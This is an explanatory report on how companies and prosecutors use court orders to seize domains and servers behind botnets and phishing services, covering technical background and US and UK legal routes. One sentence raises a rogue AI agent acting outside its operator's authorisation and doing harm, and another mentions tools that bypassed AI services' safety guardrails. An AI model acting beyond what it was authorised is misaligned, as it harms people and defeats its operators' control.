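# Court-ordered seizures of domains and servers used for automated abuse

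## How automated abuse depends on domains and servers

Court-ordered seizure is a way to stop computer crime without first catching the criminals. A judge orders the companies that supply domain names and rent out servers to switch off the domains and servers a criminal group uses, or to hand control of them to the police or the company that brought the case. The usual target is a botnet, a set of infected computers that take commands from a third party without their owners' knowledge. The botnet's operator can use it to send spam, steal passwords, empty bank accounts or flood a website with traffic until the site fails.

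Court-ordered seizures can work because operators own very little of what they use. The infected computers belong to strangers, the domain names are entries in other companies' databases, and the servers are usually in someone else's data centre. Many of these owners are ordinary businesses that obey court orders.

### From infection to first command

Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) traces the steps for two pieces of malware that the company acted against in June 2026. Amadey is a loader, a small program that fetches other malware. StealC steals passwords and other stored data. Someone searching for a free copy of a paid program might find a doctored version listed first, because criminals have bought advertisements or manipulated the search rankings. Installing that version also installs Amadey.

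Amadey now has to reach its command server, the computer from which the operator sends instructions and collects stolen data. Malware typically carries a domain name for this purpose, according to *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026). The infected computer looks up the name in the domain name system, the internet's directory, and connects to the numerical address it gets back. One of the Amadey domains that Microsoft published imitates the name of a Microsoft data-collection service, so someone skimming a network traffic log could easily miss it.

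Amadey first sends a status check, and the server returns a number that sets how long the malware sleeps between commands. Amadey then registers by sending an encrypted description of the machine's operating system, user name, administrator rights and antivirus products. After that, the server starts sending commands. Microsoft lists 19 of them, and several make the infected computer download and run a file, which is how StealC gets onto the machine.

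StealC also registers with its server. It receives an access token and a list of the browsers, mail programs and files to search, then sends back what it finds in separate encrypted messages. Stolen logins often go on sale within hours, commonly for $10 to $50 per infected machine. If registration fails, StealC shuts down at once and steals nothing, so a court order that cuts off access to the server can prevent the theft.

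### Who can switch off what

Five parties control the links in this chain, and none of them controls all of it.

| Link | Who controls it | What that party can switch off | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain ending, such as .com | Registry | Any name under the ending | The server, at its numerical address |
| Single domain name | Registrar, which sold the name | Names it sold | The server, at its numerical address |
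| Command server | Hosting provider, which rents it out | The machine and the data on it | The domain, which the operator can point at a new server |
| Connection | Network operator | Its own customers' traffic to a known address | Infected machines on other networks |
| Infected computer | Its owner | The malware itself | Every other infected machine |

Registries, the companies that run domain endings such as .com, have the widest reach because one registry can act on thousands of names sold by many different registrars. *Combatting DNS Abuse* (2021), a guide from the gTLD Registries Stakeholder Group, describes their options. The most common is suspension, in which the registry removes the name from the ending's master list so that lookups fail. The registry can also redirect the name to another server, such as a sinkhole, which defenders run to receive a botnet's traffic. It can lock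 the name, which freezes the registration details. Deletion is a poor choice because anyone can then register the name again. Registries can also transfer a name to a new holder, but they typically do so only in response to a court order.

A registry or registrar can act only on a whole domain, including every subdomain and mailbox under it. *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations*, a guide from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system, gives the example of a car dealership chain with a phishing page on one franchisee's subdomain. Suspending the domain would take down the other franchisees' sites and the company's email, so it is better for the registrar to warn the owner.

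Since April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registries and registrars to act promptly once they have usable evidence that a domain name serves a botnet, malware or phishing. A complainant can therefore often get results with a well-documented report, without going to court. However, the requirement covers generic endings but not country endings such as .at. ICANN also sets no deadline, and a registry meets the minimum by passing the evidence to the registrar. A court order can bind many companies at once and transfer the names to the plaintiff.

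### Three ways to pass on commands

In the simplest botnet, every infected machine reports to one or a few command servers. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) points out that this lets the operator watch the whole botnet. But *I Trust my Zombies* (2017) describes the central server as a single point of failure, which outsiders can use to seize the botnet.

Botnet operators have tried to protect the systems they use to send commands. Rustock, a spam botnet, used numerical addresses instead of domain names, so in 2011 Microsoft had to target the servers themselves. Hiller (2015), in *Civil Cyberconflict*, counts 96 command servers in the United States. Cyclops Blink, which US prosecutors attributed to Russian military intelligence, used a small layer of hacked network devices to pass orders to thousands of others. According to the Congressional Research Service's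 *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), the Justice Department disabled only that small layer, which cut Russia off from the rest.

Instead of relying on a fixed domain name, some malware uses a domain generation algorithm, which computes a changing list of domains at which to look for commands. Conficker, a self-spreading worm that appeared in late 2008, is the classic example. SRI International, a research institute that analyzed the worm, found that its first version generated 250 names a day from the current date and time. Every infected machine computed the same list, as did the operators, who needed to register only a few of the names to deliver instructions.

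The weakness of this design is that defenders can run the same code. Once analysts have extracted the algorithm, they can work out current and future domain names, and registries can block those names or register them first. Microsoft used this approach in March 2020 against Necurs, a botnet that had infected more than nine million computers. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* reports that the company predicted and blocked over six million future domains.

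The operator still has the advantage, because he needs only one working name while defenders have to block them all. Piscitello (2010) gives the history from inside ICANN in *Conficker Summary and Review*. At first a security firm, Support Intelligence, registered 500 Conficker names a day at its own expense. In February 2009 a coalition of registries, security companies and researchers took over the work. On 20 February, eight days after announcing the coalition, Microsoft received reports of a new version that drew on more than 50,000 names a day across 110 domain endings, up from 250 across eight in the previous version. Registries had to check an average of some 450 names per ending each day for clashes with names that customers already held. Some country registries refused to block anything without a court order. Piscitello observes that because the list changes daily, even one day's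 delay for a court can hold up the response.

Conficker's operators also moved towards a peer-to-peer network, in which infected machines pass commands to one another and there is no central server to seize. The worm accepted only code with the right cryptographic signature, so defenders who got into the network could watch it but could not use it to install a cure. About seven million computers still carried Conficker in October 2009.

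Peer-to-peer botnets are also vulnerable, because each machine relies on others for the addresses of its peers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FBI fed new routing information into Kelihos, a network of tens of thousands of infected computers, until those machines communicated only with a sinkhole. This required warrants to access private computers, a more intrusive step than having a registry edit its database. Some peer-to-peer botnets use domains as well, which makes part of the authorities' work easier. In 2014, for example, the Justice Department obtained an order for registries to block and redirect the domains of GameOver Zeus, a network that stole banking passwords.

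Waledac, a spam botnet, also used both domains and peer-to-peer communication. In February 2010 Microsoft had 277 of the botnet's domains cut off, then worked on the remaining peer-to-peer traffic by technical means. Cranton (2010) reported for Microsoft in *Cracking Down on Botnets* that within three days the vast majority of the infected machines had lost their connection to the botnet. The malware was still on those machines, because cutting off a botnet of any design does not remove it.

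### Many customers, one supplier

Criminals no longer need to build any of this themselves, because they can rent malware, phishing tools or attacks from criminal services. Hiller notes that botnets were already on sale in 2012, at $2 an hour to rent or $700 to buy. Iron Man, a phishing service that Microsoft acted against in October 2026, sold subscriptions to more than 2,300 ready-made pages that imitated banks, tax agencies and postal companies. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*, reports that Iron Man and two similar services had enabled over 750 million messages to Microsoft customers since January. When a supplier shuts down, subscribers who cannot make such pages themselves have few alternatives.

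The reach of a single seizure depends on what the supplier controls. The *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* from Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks botnets, explains that StealC's customers buy an installer for the control panel and build their own copies of the malware with it. Shutting down the supplier's shop would not affect the panels already in use. In June 2026 Microsoft and its partners therefore had to find and act against more than 200 command domains and addresses across StealC and Amadey.

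Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) compares cybercrime to an assembly line, in which one tool gains access, another steals credentials, and other criminals sell or exploit the access. Separate developers wrote Amadey and StealC, but Microsoft's analysts found that both relied on the same infrastructure, and its lawyers treated them as parts of one conspiracy. Microsoft argues that disrupting several stages at once makes it harder for criminals to recover. This is plausible, but Microsoft is the plaintiff, and only measurements taken after a takedown can test the claim.

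### The orders and their origins

An operator who hears of a lawsuit can move the botnet before the hearing. Plaintiffs therefore ask for an ex parte order, which a judge issues after hearing only from them. In US civil cases this is normally a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that lasts until the court can hear the request for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. A restraining order issued without notice to the other side lasts up to 14 days unless the court extends it, and the plaintiff must show, among other things, a threat of immediate and irreparable harm. The court papers in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) show the usual sequence, with a federal court in Florida issuing a restraining order against five unnamed defendants in June 2026 and a preliminary injunction in July.

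The Conficker coalition of 2009 relied mostly on voluntary cooperation. On 22 February 2010, Microsoft obtained a sealed restraining order from a federal court in Virginia against 277 domains used by the Waledac botnet. According to the ABA Journal, this was reportedly the first use of the tactic against a global malware attack. One of the domains belonged to a man who said he knew nothing of the botnet. Microsoft bought it from him and helped clean his computer. In 2011 the Justice Department acted against Coreflood, the first active botnet that US law enforcement shut down, and police forces later took over whole botnets such as Emotet and Qakbot. Microsoft alone has filed around 40 cases since 2008. Its targets in 2026 included Tycoon 2FA, a phishing service that lost 330 domains, as well as Amadey, StealC and the three phishing services targeted in October. *Justice Department strips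 malware blamed for US cyberattacks* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November the Justice Department announced it had removed Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seized US domains. Officials blame the malware for ransomware attacks on at least 44 US victims.

The number of seized domains is a poor measure of success, since an operator can register new ones. Better measures are how long an order takes to obtain, both the first time and when the operator moves, and how often the target resumes operation on new infrastructure. A newer question is whether the same procedure would work on a rogue AI agent, an AI system that acts on its own over many steps, outside what its operator authorised, and does harm.

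## Choosing a legal route

The legal route depends mostly on who wants the seizure and where the providers that control the domains and servers are based. A private company can sue, and prosecutors can ask a judge for an injunction or a warrant. Both can also go to a foreign court or ask the providers to act without a court order. Large takedowns often combine several of these routes because each one leaves part of the infrastructure out of reach.

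### A private civil suit

A private plaintiff needs a legal claim of its own, so it must show that the operator has wronged it as well as the public. Microsoft has rarely had trouble finding one. Lubin and Marinotti (2021), in *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated*, list the claims it has used successfully, including violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law; negligence; trademark and copyright claims; and trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property. The plaintiff must also convince the judge that the harm is too urgent to wait for a trial.

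Microsoft's 2011 case against Rustock was the first to use trademark law to disable a botnet, according to iTnews' *Offensive action against botnets*. The US trademark statute allows a company to seize counterfeit goods and the means of making them, and Microsoft used it to seize servers. In a more recent suit over fraudulently obtained certificates that made malware look like legitimate software, Microsoft added claims of racketeering and breach of contract, internetcases reports.

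The defendants are usually unknown and probably abroad, so the companies that hold their infrastructure carry out the order. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an order against Trickbot, a botnet that other criminals used to install ransomware. The order required data centres and hosting providers in six US states to block traffic to listed addresses and disable the servers behind them. Microsoft could also send these companies new addresses as the botnet's operators moved.

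Lubin and Marinotti worry about this flexibility. They argue that judges who hear only from the plaintiff cannot properly check a list of addresses, and that plaintiffs use temporary orders to get a permanent result without proving their case. They cite a 2014 order that Microsoft obtained against a botnet of 18,000 machines. The order cut off nearly five million innocent subdomains. Their objection applies equally to government orders obtained the same way.

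A US civil order has little force against a foreign company with no US presence, and it does not let the plaintiff enter victims' computers. *The feds want private companies to take the fight to cybercriminals* (Robles, 2026) describes a US programme announced in August that may soon give vetted companies a more active role against transnational criminal groups, under the supervision of the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security.

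### The government's narrower injunction

Federal prosecutors can also sue for an injunction, but only against certain kinds of crime. They have two statutes for this, and neither covers hacking as such. The first, 18 U.S.C. 1345, covers fraud, certain false claims and statements to the government, banking violations and health care offences. The second, 18 U.S.C. 2521, covers the illegal interception of communications (wiretapping).

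The government's power to seek injunctions against botnets has been narrower than Microsoft's. A victim of hacking can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and ask for an injunction. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the same act, but Congress did not include it among the offences for which section 1345 allows an injunction. A botnet that steals banking passwords fits both statutes the government uses to seek injunctions. One that only floods websites with traffic may fit neither, even though the owners of those websites could sue.

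Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords, was a good fit for a civil suit. Krebs on Security (2011) reports that it had infected some 378,000 computers by 2008, and that thieves took $151,201 from one investment firm in North Carolina. On 11 April 2011 the US Attorney's office in Connecticut filed a civil complaint against 13 unnamed defendants, alleging wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception. The court authorised the government to seize 29 domains.

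The U.S. government used three kinds of court order against the Coreflood malware on 12 April 2011, according to the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Search warrants let agents take five command servers, a seizure warrant covered the domains, and a temporary restraining order let the government run two substitute servers. When an infected computer contacted a substitute server for instructions, the server sent Coreflood a command to stop running.

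The instruction worked only until the computer was restarted, when Coreflood would try to run again. The government therefore needed a longer-lasting order, and asked for a preliminary injunction on 23 April. By then it had emailed the court papers to the defendants' last known addresses and posted them online, and the case had been reported as far away as Moscow. No defendant came forward to contest the request. The court granted the injunction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction*.

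Within ten days, daily contacts from infected US computers to the substitute servers had fallen by nearly 90%. A computer that restarts several times a day makes contact several times, so this figure does not measure the number of infected machines. Contacts from outside the United States fell by more than 75%, even though the restraining order did not apply there and the servers never sent those computers the stop instruction. The government's main explanation was that Coreflood could no longer update itself, which gave antivirus companies time to catch up. If so, much of the decline came from seizing the domains and servers and would have happened without the stop instruction.

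The instruction still helped victims. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers, and because the malware had stopped running, staff could focus on repairs. The government also planned to remove Coreflood from identifiable victims' computers, but only with their written consent. Even so, iTnews reports that some security specialists wondered how the Justice Department could send commands to private computers without breaking the hacking law itself.

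Prosecutors used the same two statutes against GameOver Zeus in 2014, Bugat (also known as Dridex) in 2015 and Kelihos in 2017. Bugat, like Coreflood, stole banking passwords. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion* accuses Maksim Yakubets and other alleged Bugat operators of a "massive fraud and wiretapping scheme", naming the two kinds of crime that the statutes cover.

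The Justice Department has asked Congress for a wider power. According to SecurityWeek, Leslie Caldwell, then an assistant attorney general, argued that the government would still have to show that it was likely to win and that an injunction served the public interest, and that anyone affected could still ask the court to change the order. But botnet operators seldom appear in court, as in the Coreflood case, and innocent customers of a hosting provider may learn of an order only when their sites go down.

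The International Cybercrime Prevention Act, which a group of senators reintroduced in June 2021, would have added hacking that damages at least 100 computers in a year to the offences covered by section 1345. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill's description of that damage seems to cover botnets. Lubin and Marinotti count five attempts to pass the bill in roughly the same form, and none has become law. Congress last amended section 1345 in 2002, according to the edition of the US Code published by GovInfo (2022). The April 2026 version of PolicyRisk's *Injunctions against fraud* lists the same categories of offence, so Congress had not widened the power by then.

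### Warrants for property and infected machines

The gap matters less when prosecutors only want to take a domain or a server, because they can use a warrant, and hacking is a sufficient basis for one. Investigators must show probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the property is connected with a crime and that they will find it where they propose to look. If they do, the judge must issue the warrant. Unlike with an injunction, the judge does not separately consider whether the seizure would serve the public interest.

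The government can also seize domains and servers under forfeiture law, which lets it confiscate property connected with a crime. Criminal forfeiture normally follows a conviction, but in 2018 the Justice Department used it to get a warrant for a domain that a botnet used to receive commands. In civil forfeiture, the government sues the property itself, which is useful when investigators cannot identify or arrest the owner.

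A warrant has to describe what investigators may take, and they generally have 14 days to carry it out. If the operator registers another domain a month later, investigators need another warrant. In the Trickbot case, by contrast, the original order required hosting providers to consider new addresses from Microsoft.

US investigators can use a remote-search warrant to search infected computers. Since 2016, one judge has been able to authorise such searches of hacked machines in five or more federal court districts. The warrant can cover malware that remains after the domains are gone, but it does not require a registrar or hosting provider to act.

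### Courts outside the United States

Any American route works best when an American company controls the infrastructure. Verisign, an American company, runs .com, so a US court can often reach a .com domain even when everyone else involved is abroad. In June 2026 a Texas court ordered Verisign to lock the domain of a pornography site whose owner had ignored the state's age-check law. The owner was in Luxembourg and the registrar was Czech. Domain Brief's *Ein Gericht in Texas hat eine .com-Domain weltweit abschalten lassen* reports that the site became unreachable through its domain worldwide.

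The owner never appeared in court, so nobody argued over whether Texas had jurisdiction. SIDN, which runs the Dutch ending .nl, has warned European holders of .com names about this risk. SIDN and the .eu registry are both outside US jurisdiction.

Foreign courts, in turn, have trouble getting American companies to act. In July 2026, GoDaddy, a large US registrar, was fighting a Delhi court order on fake websites (Constantin, 2026, *GoDaddy warns India's fake-site crackdown could backfire*). GoDaddy argued that ending default privacy for domain owners could expose millions of innocent people. A plaintiff who needs a domain switched off immediately may face delays if the registrar contests a foreign order.

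#### RedVDS: following the server to Britain

Microsoft had brought all its earlier civil cases against cybercrime in the United States. In January 2026 it also went to a British court to shut down RedVDS, a service that rented virtual computers to criminals for as little as $24 a month. Microsoft (2026) says the machines ran unlicensed software, including Windows. In one month, more than 2,600 of them sent Microsoft customers an average of a million phishing messages a day.

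Many of the customers tried to divert business payments. They broke into an email account, read the messages until a large payment was due, then posed as a trusted contact and sent new bank details. H2-Pharma, a drug company in Alabama, lost more than $7.3 million this way. A condominium association in Florida lost nearly $500,000 that residents had paid towards repairs. Both joined Microsoft, whose products the criminals had misused, as co-plaintiffs. Microsoft put reported US losses at about $40 million since March 2025 and said the real figure was far higher.

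Microsoft chose the UK courts because a British provider hosted the RedVDS infrastructure, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*. More than 7,500 of the victims were also in the UK. Microsoft obtained separate orders there and in Florida, and seized two domains, for the marketplace and the customer portal. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Legal Action Disrupts RedVDS Cybercrime Infrastructure Used for Online Fraud* (2026) lists three domains that went offline. German prosecutors and police took part in the operation, and Microsoft worked with Europol, the EU's police agency, to disrupt the wider network of servers and payment systems.

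The legal basis of the British case is less clear. The English lawyers Walsh, Mercer and Bugg wrote soon afterwards that details of the proceedings were not yet public. They inferred from the seizure notice on the RedVDS website that Microsoft had based its claim on pirated copies of its Windows Server software. That would make RedVDS a useful precedent for software companies whose products criminals copy, but less useful for a bank or a hospital, which would need some other claim.

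English courts have other powers that may help a private claimant. In 2026 the drug maker Novo Nordisk won an order for major British internet providers to block four websites selling fake versions of its weight-loss and diabetes drugs, as CMS's *Pulling no punches* explains. Such an order does not depend on a foreign host or registrar, but it protects only customers of the providers it covers. The courts can also stop companies from warning the people behind a site. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *MKR -v- Cloudflare and others (anonymity order)* barred the internet company Cloudflare and others from telling anyone associated with the domains about the claim.

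#### Britain's new suspension orders

Parliament has also created a power specifically for suspending domain names and IP addresses (the numerical addresses of servers) in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. According to *UK Crime and Policing Act*, a guide from the .uk registry Nominet, police, the National Crime Agency, the tax authority, the financial regulator and the Gambling Commission will be able to apply to a judge, but private companies will not.

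For a domain name, the applicant must meet four conditions:

- Someone is using the name for serious crime, or will do so.
- There is a link to the UK, such as a British user or victim, or a server in the country. Unlicensed gambling also qualifies.
- Blocking access is necessary and proportionate.
- Access will continue without an order, or blocking it some other way would seriously harm the effort against the crime.

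Serious crime includes offences that bring substantial financial gain, so a profitable phishing service should qualify. An order can last up to 12 months, can be extended, and can prohibit disclosure. If the order is addressed to the registry, for example, the registry may be unable to warn the registrar.

The government wanted the power mainly for dealing with overseas companies, which do not always act on informal requests from British investigators. The Act therefore applies to registries and registrars abroad. Foreign companies may still not obey, as India's experience with GoDaddy suggests.

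The power did not take effect when the Act passed. It needs further regulations, which the Home Office expected to have in place by the end of November 2026, though it called the timing indicative. The court procedure for suspension orders starts on the same date as the power, under *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026). The first provisions of the Act started in June and mostly concerned front-line policing, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). It is unclear whether the Home Office met its November date, so anyone planning an application would first need to check whether the regulations have been made.

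### Asking the provider

Many cases don't require a court order. Nominet already suspends .uk names at the request of law enforcement agencies, and the British government has assured it that voluntary suspension will remain the first resort. SIDN does something similar in the Netherlands. According to Domain Brief's *Eine Registry darf sich auf die Behörde verlassen*, it received 187 requests and took action 64 times in the first half of 2026, compared with 87 requests and 22 actions in all of 2025.

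One of these cases concerned how closely a registry must check an agency's claims. In February SIDN cut off professor.nl after the Dutch health inspectorate said the site was selling designer drugs. The site's owner complained that SIDN had given no reasons and had not heard the owner's side. In July an appeals board ruled for SIDN, finding that a registry may rely on an agency's account if the request gives adequate reasons. But the board called disconnection a last resort and told SIDN to document its decisions and, where necessary, weigh the owner's interests.

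Private companies can make requests too, and ICANN contracts require registrars to act on well-documented reports of botnets, malware or phishing. These contracts do not bind hosting providers. They may also do little against a site like the RedVDS marketplace, which sold the machines that criminals used for phishing but was not itself a phishing page.

The other difficulty is keeping the case secret. According to iTnews, companies often tell a customer about a subpoena unless the case is under seal, and the customer may then destroy evidence. An ordinary abuse report carries the same risk. It works well for a single phishing page that the provider can remove, but it is a poor choice for a botnet whose operator could move everything overnight.

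### Comparing the routes

| Route | Who may ask | What they must show | What it reaches | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private civil suit in the US | A company or person with a claim | A likely win and urgent harm | Domains and servers held by US companies, including new ones if the order allows | Most foreign companies; victims' computers |
| US government injunction | Federal prosecutors | Fraud, illegal interception or another listed offence | Domains, servers and, as with Coreflood, instructions to infected US machines | Hacking with no listed offence; most foreign companies |
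| Seizure or forfeiture warrant | US investigators and prosecutors | Probable cause | Specific domains and servers in US hands | Anything the operator sets up later |
| Remote-search warrant | US investigators and prosecutors | Probable cause and hacked machines in five or more districts | Infected computers | Registrars and hosting providers |
| Court outside the US | Private claimants or police, depending on the country | Whatever local law requires | Hosts, registrars and internet providers in that country | Foreign companies that resist the order |
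| Request without a court | Anyone | Evidence the provider accepts | Any provider willing to act | Providers that refuse; secrecy is uncertain |

Suppose a bank finds a phishing service that imitates its login page. The service uses a .com domain from a US registrar and a server rented from a Dutch company, and the bank doesn't know who runs the service.

The bank can sue in the United States without knowing the operator's name, as the government did with Coreflood. The bank's trademark on the copied login page gives it a claim, and a sealed order can require the registrar to switch off the domain. If the registrar is slow, the bank can turn to Verisign. Neither step affects the Dutch server, and the operator could soon point a new domain at it.

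For the server, the bank can go to a Dutch court or take its evidence to the Dutch police. It could also ask the hosting provider directly, but should first find out whether the provider would warn its customer. If the provider might do so, the bank should wait until the US order is ready and approach the provider on the day the domain goes down.

Prosecutors handling the same case would probably start with a seizure warrant for the domain and ask the Dutch authorities to seize the server, much as Estonian authorities seized earlier Coreflood servers at American request. Because phishing is fraud, they could also seek an injunction under section 1345. An injunction would be worth the extra work if they expected the operator to keep registering new domains, or if they needed a substitute server to send a stop command to malware the service had put on victims' computers.

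## Getting an emergency order from a US civil court

A company that sues in the United States has to persuade a judge to act before the operator learns of the case. It files almost everything at once: a complaint, sworn evidence, a list of domains and addresses, a request for secrecy and usually a draft order for the judge to sign.

### Whom to sue, and where

The company rarely knows who runs the botnet, so it sues "John Does", a placeholder name for people it hopes to identify later. In the Waledac case, Microsoft sued 27 Does listed in the records as owners of the domains. Hiller explains that Microsoft named extra Does in case the operators had hijacked some of the domains, so that the real owners could defend their rights. If the company knows the defendants' names, it uses them. Microsoft's *Complaint* against sellers of fraudulent Outlook accounts named three people living in Vietnam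 and listed their email addresses.

Suing unknown people also gives the plaintiff a way to find them. *How to Fight Foreign Hackers With Civil Litigation* (Dwyer, Peretti and Skahill, 2022) reports that courts have given Microsoft six months to subpoena registrars, hosting companies, email services and payment providers for identifying records. Even if those records don't lead to a name, they may reveal more of the operator's addresses and domains.

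The plaintiff can sue in any federal district where it has found victims. Many choose the Eastern District of Virginia because Verisign, the .com registry, is there and the judges have been receptive. Google sued the operators of BadBox 2.0 in New York, where the court accepted jurisdiction because they had infected devices in the district, sent commands to those devices and sold access to them.

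### The claims

Plaintiffs usually start with a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires harm such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The hacked computers mostly belong to the plaintiff's customers, but courts have accepted the plaintiff's own costs as a loss. In a case against NSO Group, an Israeli surveillance company, a California court let WhatsApp sue over the cost of upgrading its system in response to the intrusion. In a case against a Russian military hacking group, Microsoft put the average cost of dealing with an intrusion on a customer's network at $250,000 to $1.3 million.

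Trademark law fits well when criminals copy a login page or send spam in a company's name. Microsoft has stretched it to cover malware that alters Windows. In the Trickbot complaint, which Krebs on Security quotes, the company argued that the malware corrupts Windows and turns it into a tool for theft, while the damaged product still carries the Microsoft and Windows trademarks. *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020) also reports that Microsoft relied on a claim of trademark abuse to get the order.

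A claim under RICO, the federal racketeering law, requires more work because the plaintiff must show that the defendants formed an enterprise, committed a pattern of listed crimes and injured its business or property. Google described BadBox 2.0 as four cooperating groups. One ran the command servers, and another put malware on devices before they were sold. A third made apps that displayed hidden advertisements, and the fourth used fake games to load advertisements in hidden browser windows. Google's injuries included refunds to advertisers and the cost of investigating. RICO suits cases against criminal services in which different people write the malware, run the servers and sell the access.

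Trespass to chattels is a state-law claim. Microsoft used it against the Waledac botnet because the botnet had accessed Microsoft's computers without permission and sent unwanted email through them. Plaintiffs add other claims to fit the facts. For example, Microsoft (2025) used a copyright law against people whose tools bypassed the safety guardrails of AI services.

Plaintiffs file several claims partly because a judge may not accept them all. In a 2020 case against two unnamed defendants, a magistrate judge recommended judgment for Microsoft on five of its claims, according to Justia's *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021). The court granted Microsoft's motion only in part, but those five claims were enough to make the injunction permanent.

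### Evidence and the list of targets

Most of the evidence comes from declarations, which are sworn written statements by investigators. They have to show how the malware works, whom it harms and why each domain or address belongs to the botnet. In the Waledac papers, Microsoft described four layers: infected home computers that sent spam, machines that relayed messages, servers that hid the operator, and the main command servers. It identified 273 domains that connected these layers and said they had no legitimate purpose, then later added four more domains.

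A plaintiff can use evidence from outside experts as well as its own staff. In the Trickbot case, Microsoft sued together with a financial industry group, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center. Symantec's *Trickbot* says the order was based on technical evidence from Symantec's researchers and others.

The domains and addresses go into an appendix. Registries and hosts will act on whatever it lists, so mistakes can hurt innocent people. Federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires, without referring the reader to the complaint or another document (University of Iowa, *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*). The BadBox order doesn't follow this rule closely, because it relies on an appendix to the complaint for the domains and on Google's other court papers for a description of the botnet. A careful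 plaintiff would put both in the order itself.

### Secrecy, notice and the bond

Court files are normally public, so the plaintiff asks the judge to seal the case until the seizure is complete. In the Amadey and StealC case, the Florida court sealed the file, allowed early subpoenas and issued the restraining order on the same day, according to papers published by Microsoft.

After the seizure, the plaintiff has to tell the defendants about the case. Under *Rule 65. Injunctions and Restraining Orders* (GovInfo, 2010), a court can issue a restraining order without notifying the defendants, but it can issue a preliminary injunction only after they have had notice. Many of the Waledac domains had Chinese addresses in their records, though these were probably false. Microsoft promised to send the papers through the Chinese Ministry of Justice and by email, fax and post, and it put translations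 on a website. Nobody replied, although someone using Russian addresses probed the site.

Courts now readily accept notice by email and on a website. In the BadBox case, the judge let Google use any email addresses that it had discovered or that hosting companies had on file, and found that online notice was the most likely to reach people who worked online. Google also had to send letters to any defendants whose postal addresses it had.

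Disputes over notice can delay the plaintiff's case. Google sued two Russians, Dmitry Starovikov and Alexander Filippov, over the Glupteba botnet in 2021. They didn't answer the complaint, and the court clerk recorded a default against them. According to SDNY Blog, they then appeared, said they had never received the papers, and disputed the court's jurisdiction. The judge set the default aside.

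The plaintiff must also post a bond to cover the costs and damages of any party later found to have been wrongly restrained. Google's bond was $75,000. The federal government doesn't have to post one.

### The four-factor test

The judge considers four factors before granting a preliminary injunction, and in New York the same test applies to a restraining order. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025) applies each factor to BadBox 2.0.

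The plaintiff first has to show irreparable harm, meaning harm that money paid later wouldn't repair. Google argued that the operators could use over ten million infected devices for ransomware or denial-of-service attacks at any moment. The devices ran Android software that Google had created, so the fraud also damaged its reputation. Google had lost money too. Courts can usually remedy that with damages, but the judge found that these defendants were unlikely to pay.

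Plaintiffs can also strengthen their request by showing that less drastic measures have failed. In the case over fraudulent code-signing certificates, Microsoft had revoked more than 200 certificates in October 2025, but the scheme continued. Internet Cases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026) reports that the court counted this in favour of an order.

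Likelihood of success means the plaintiff would probably win at trial. New York courts can also accept a serious question about the merits. The judge found that Google had met both standards for its hacking and racketeering claims. A well-documented application should usually pass because no defendant is there to dispute the evidence.

To weigh the balance of hardships, the judge compares the harm the plaintiff would suffer without an order with the harm the defendants would suffer under one. In the BadBox case this was easy, since nobody has a legitimate reason to spread malware. The comparison covers only the parties to the lawsuit, so the judge would have to consider losses to an innocent business that shares a server with a botnet as part of the public interest.

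The last factor was the public interest. The court found that the operators were infecting devices and selling access to them every day, and that the public benefits when courts enforce the laws against hacking and racketeering.

Federal prosecutors have argued that they do not have to meet most of these requirements. In its 2015 case against Bugat, the U.S. Department of Justice told the court that Congress had already decided such crimes harm the public when it authorised injunctions against them, so the government had to prove only the violation. Courts disagree about whether the government must show that a violation is more likely than not, or only probable cause.

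### Acting without notice: Rule 65(b)

Rule 65(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets two conditions for a restraining order without notice:

- A sworn statement or verified complaint must set out specific facts clearly showing that immediate and irreparable harm will occur before the other side can be heard.
- The plaintiff's lawyer must certify in writing any efforts to give notice, and why the court should not require it.

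An FBI agent justified secrecy in the Bugat case by telling the court that the operators could update nearly the whole botnet within 24 hours and had done so after the GameOver Zeus takedown. In the Waledac case, Microsoft relied on a 1979 decision in a case involving the fashion company Louis Vuitton, which allowed an order without notice because the defendant might otherwise get rid of the evidence. Microsoft also cited a 2009 case in which the Federal Trade Commission shut down an internet provider that hosted botnet servers.

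The rule gives the defendant some protection after the restraining order is issued. According to CounselStack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, the court must hold a hearing on the preliminary injunction as early as possible, and must dissolve the restraining order if the plaintiff doesn't pursue the injunction. A defendant can ask the court to lift or change the order on two days' notice. An innocent domain owner could use these rights, but they are of little use to someone who would have to admit to running a botnet to exercise them.

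### Binding companies that did nothing wrong

An injunction binds the defendants, their employees and agents, and anyone in "active concert or participation" with them who knows about the order. A registry that sold a domain through the ordinary process does not seem to be in concert with a criminal. Plaintiffs therefore also cite the All Writs Act, which allows federal courts to issue orders needed to make their decisions effective. In another Microsoft case, the company relied on this act as well as on Rule 65(b) and trademark law, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause Re Preliminary Injunction* (2020).

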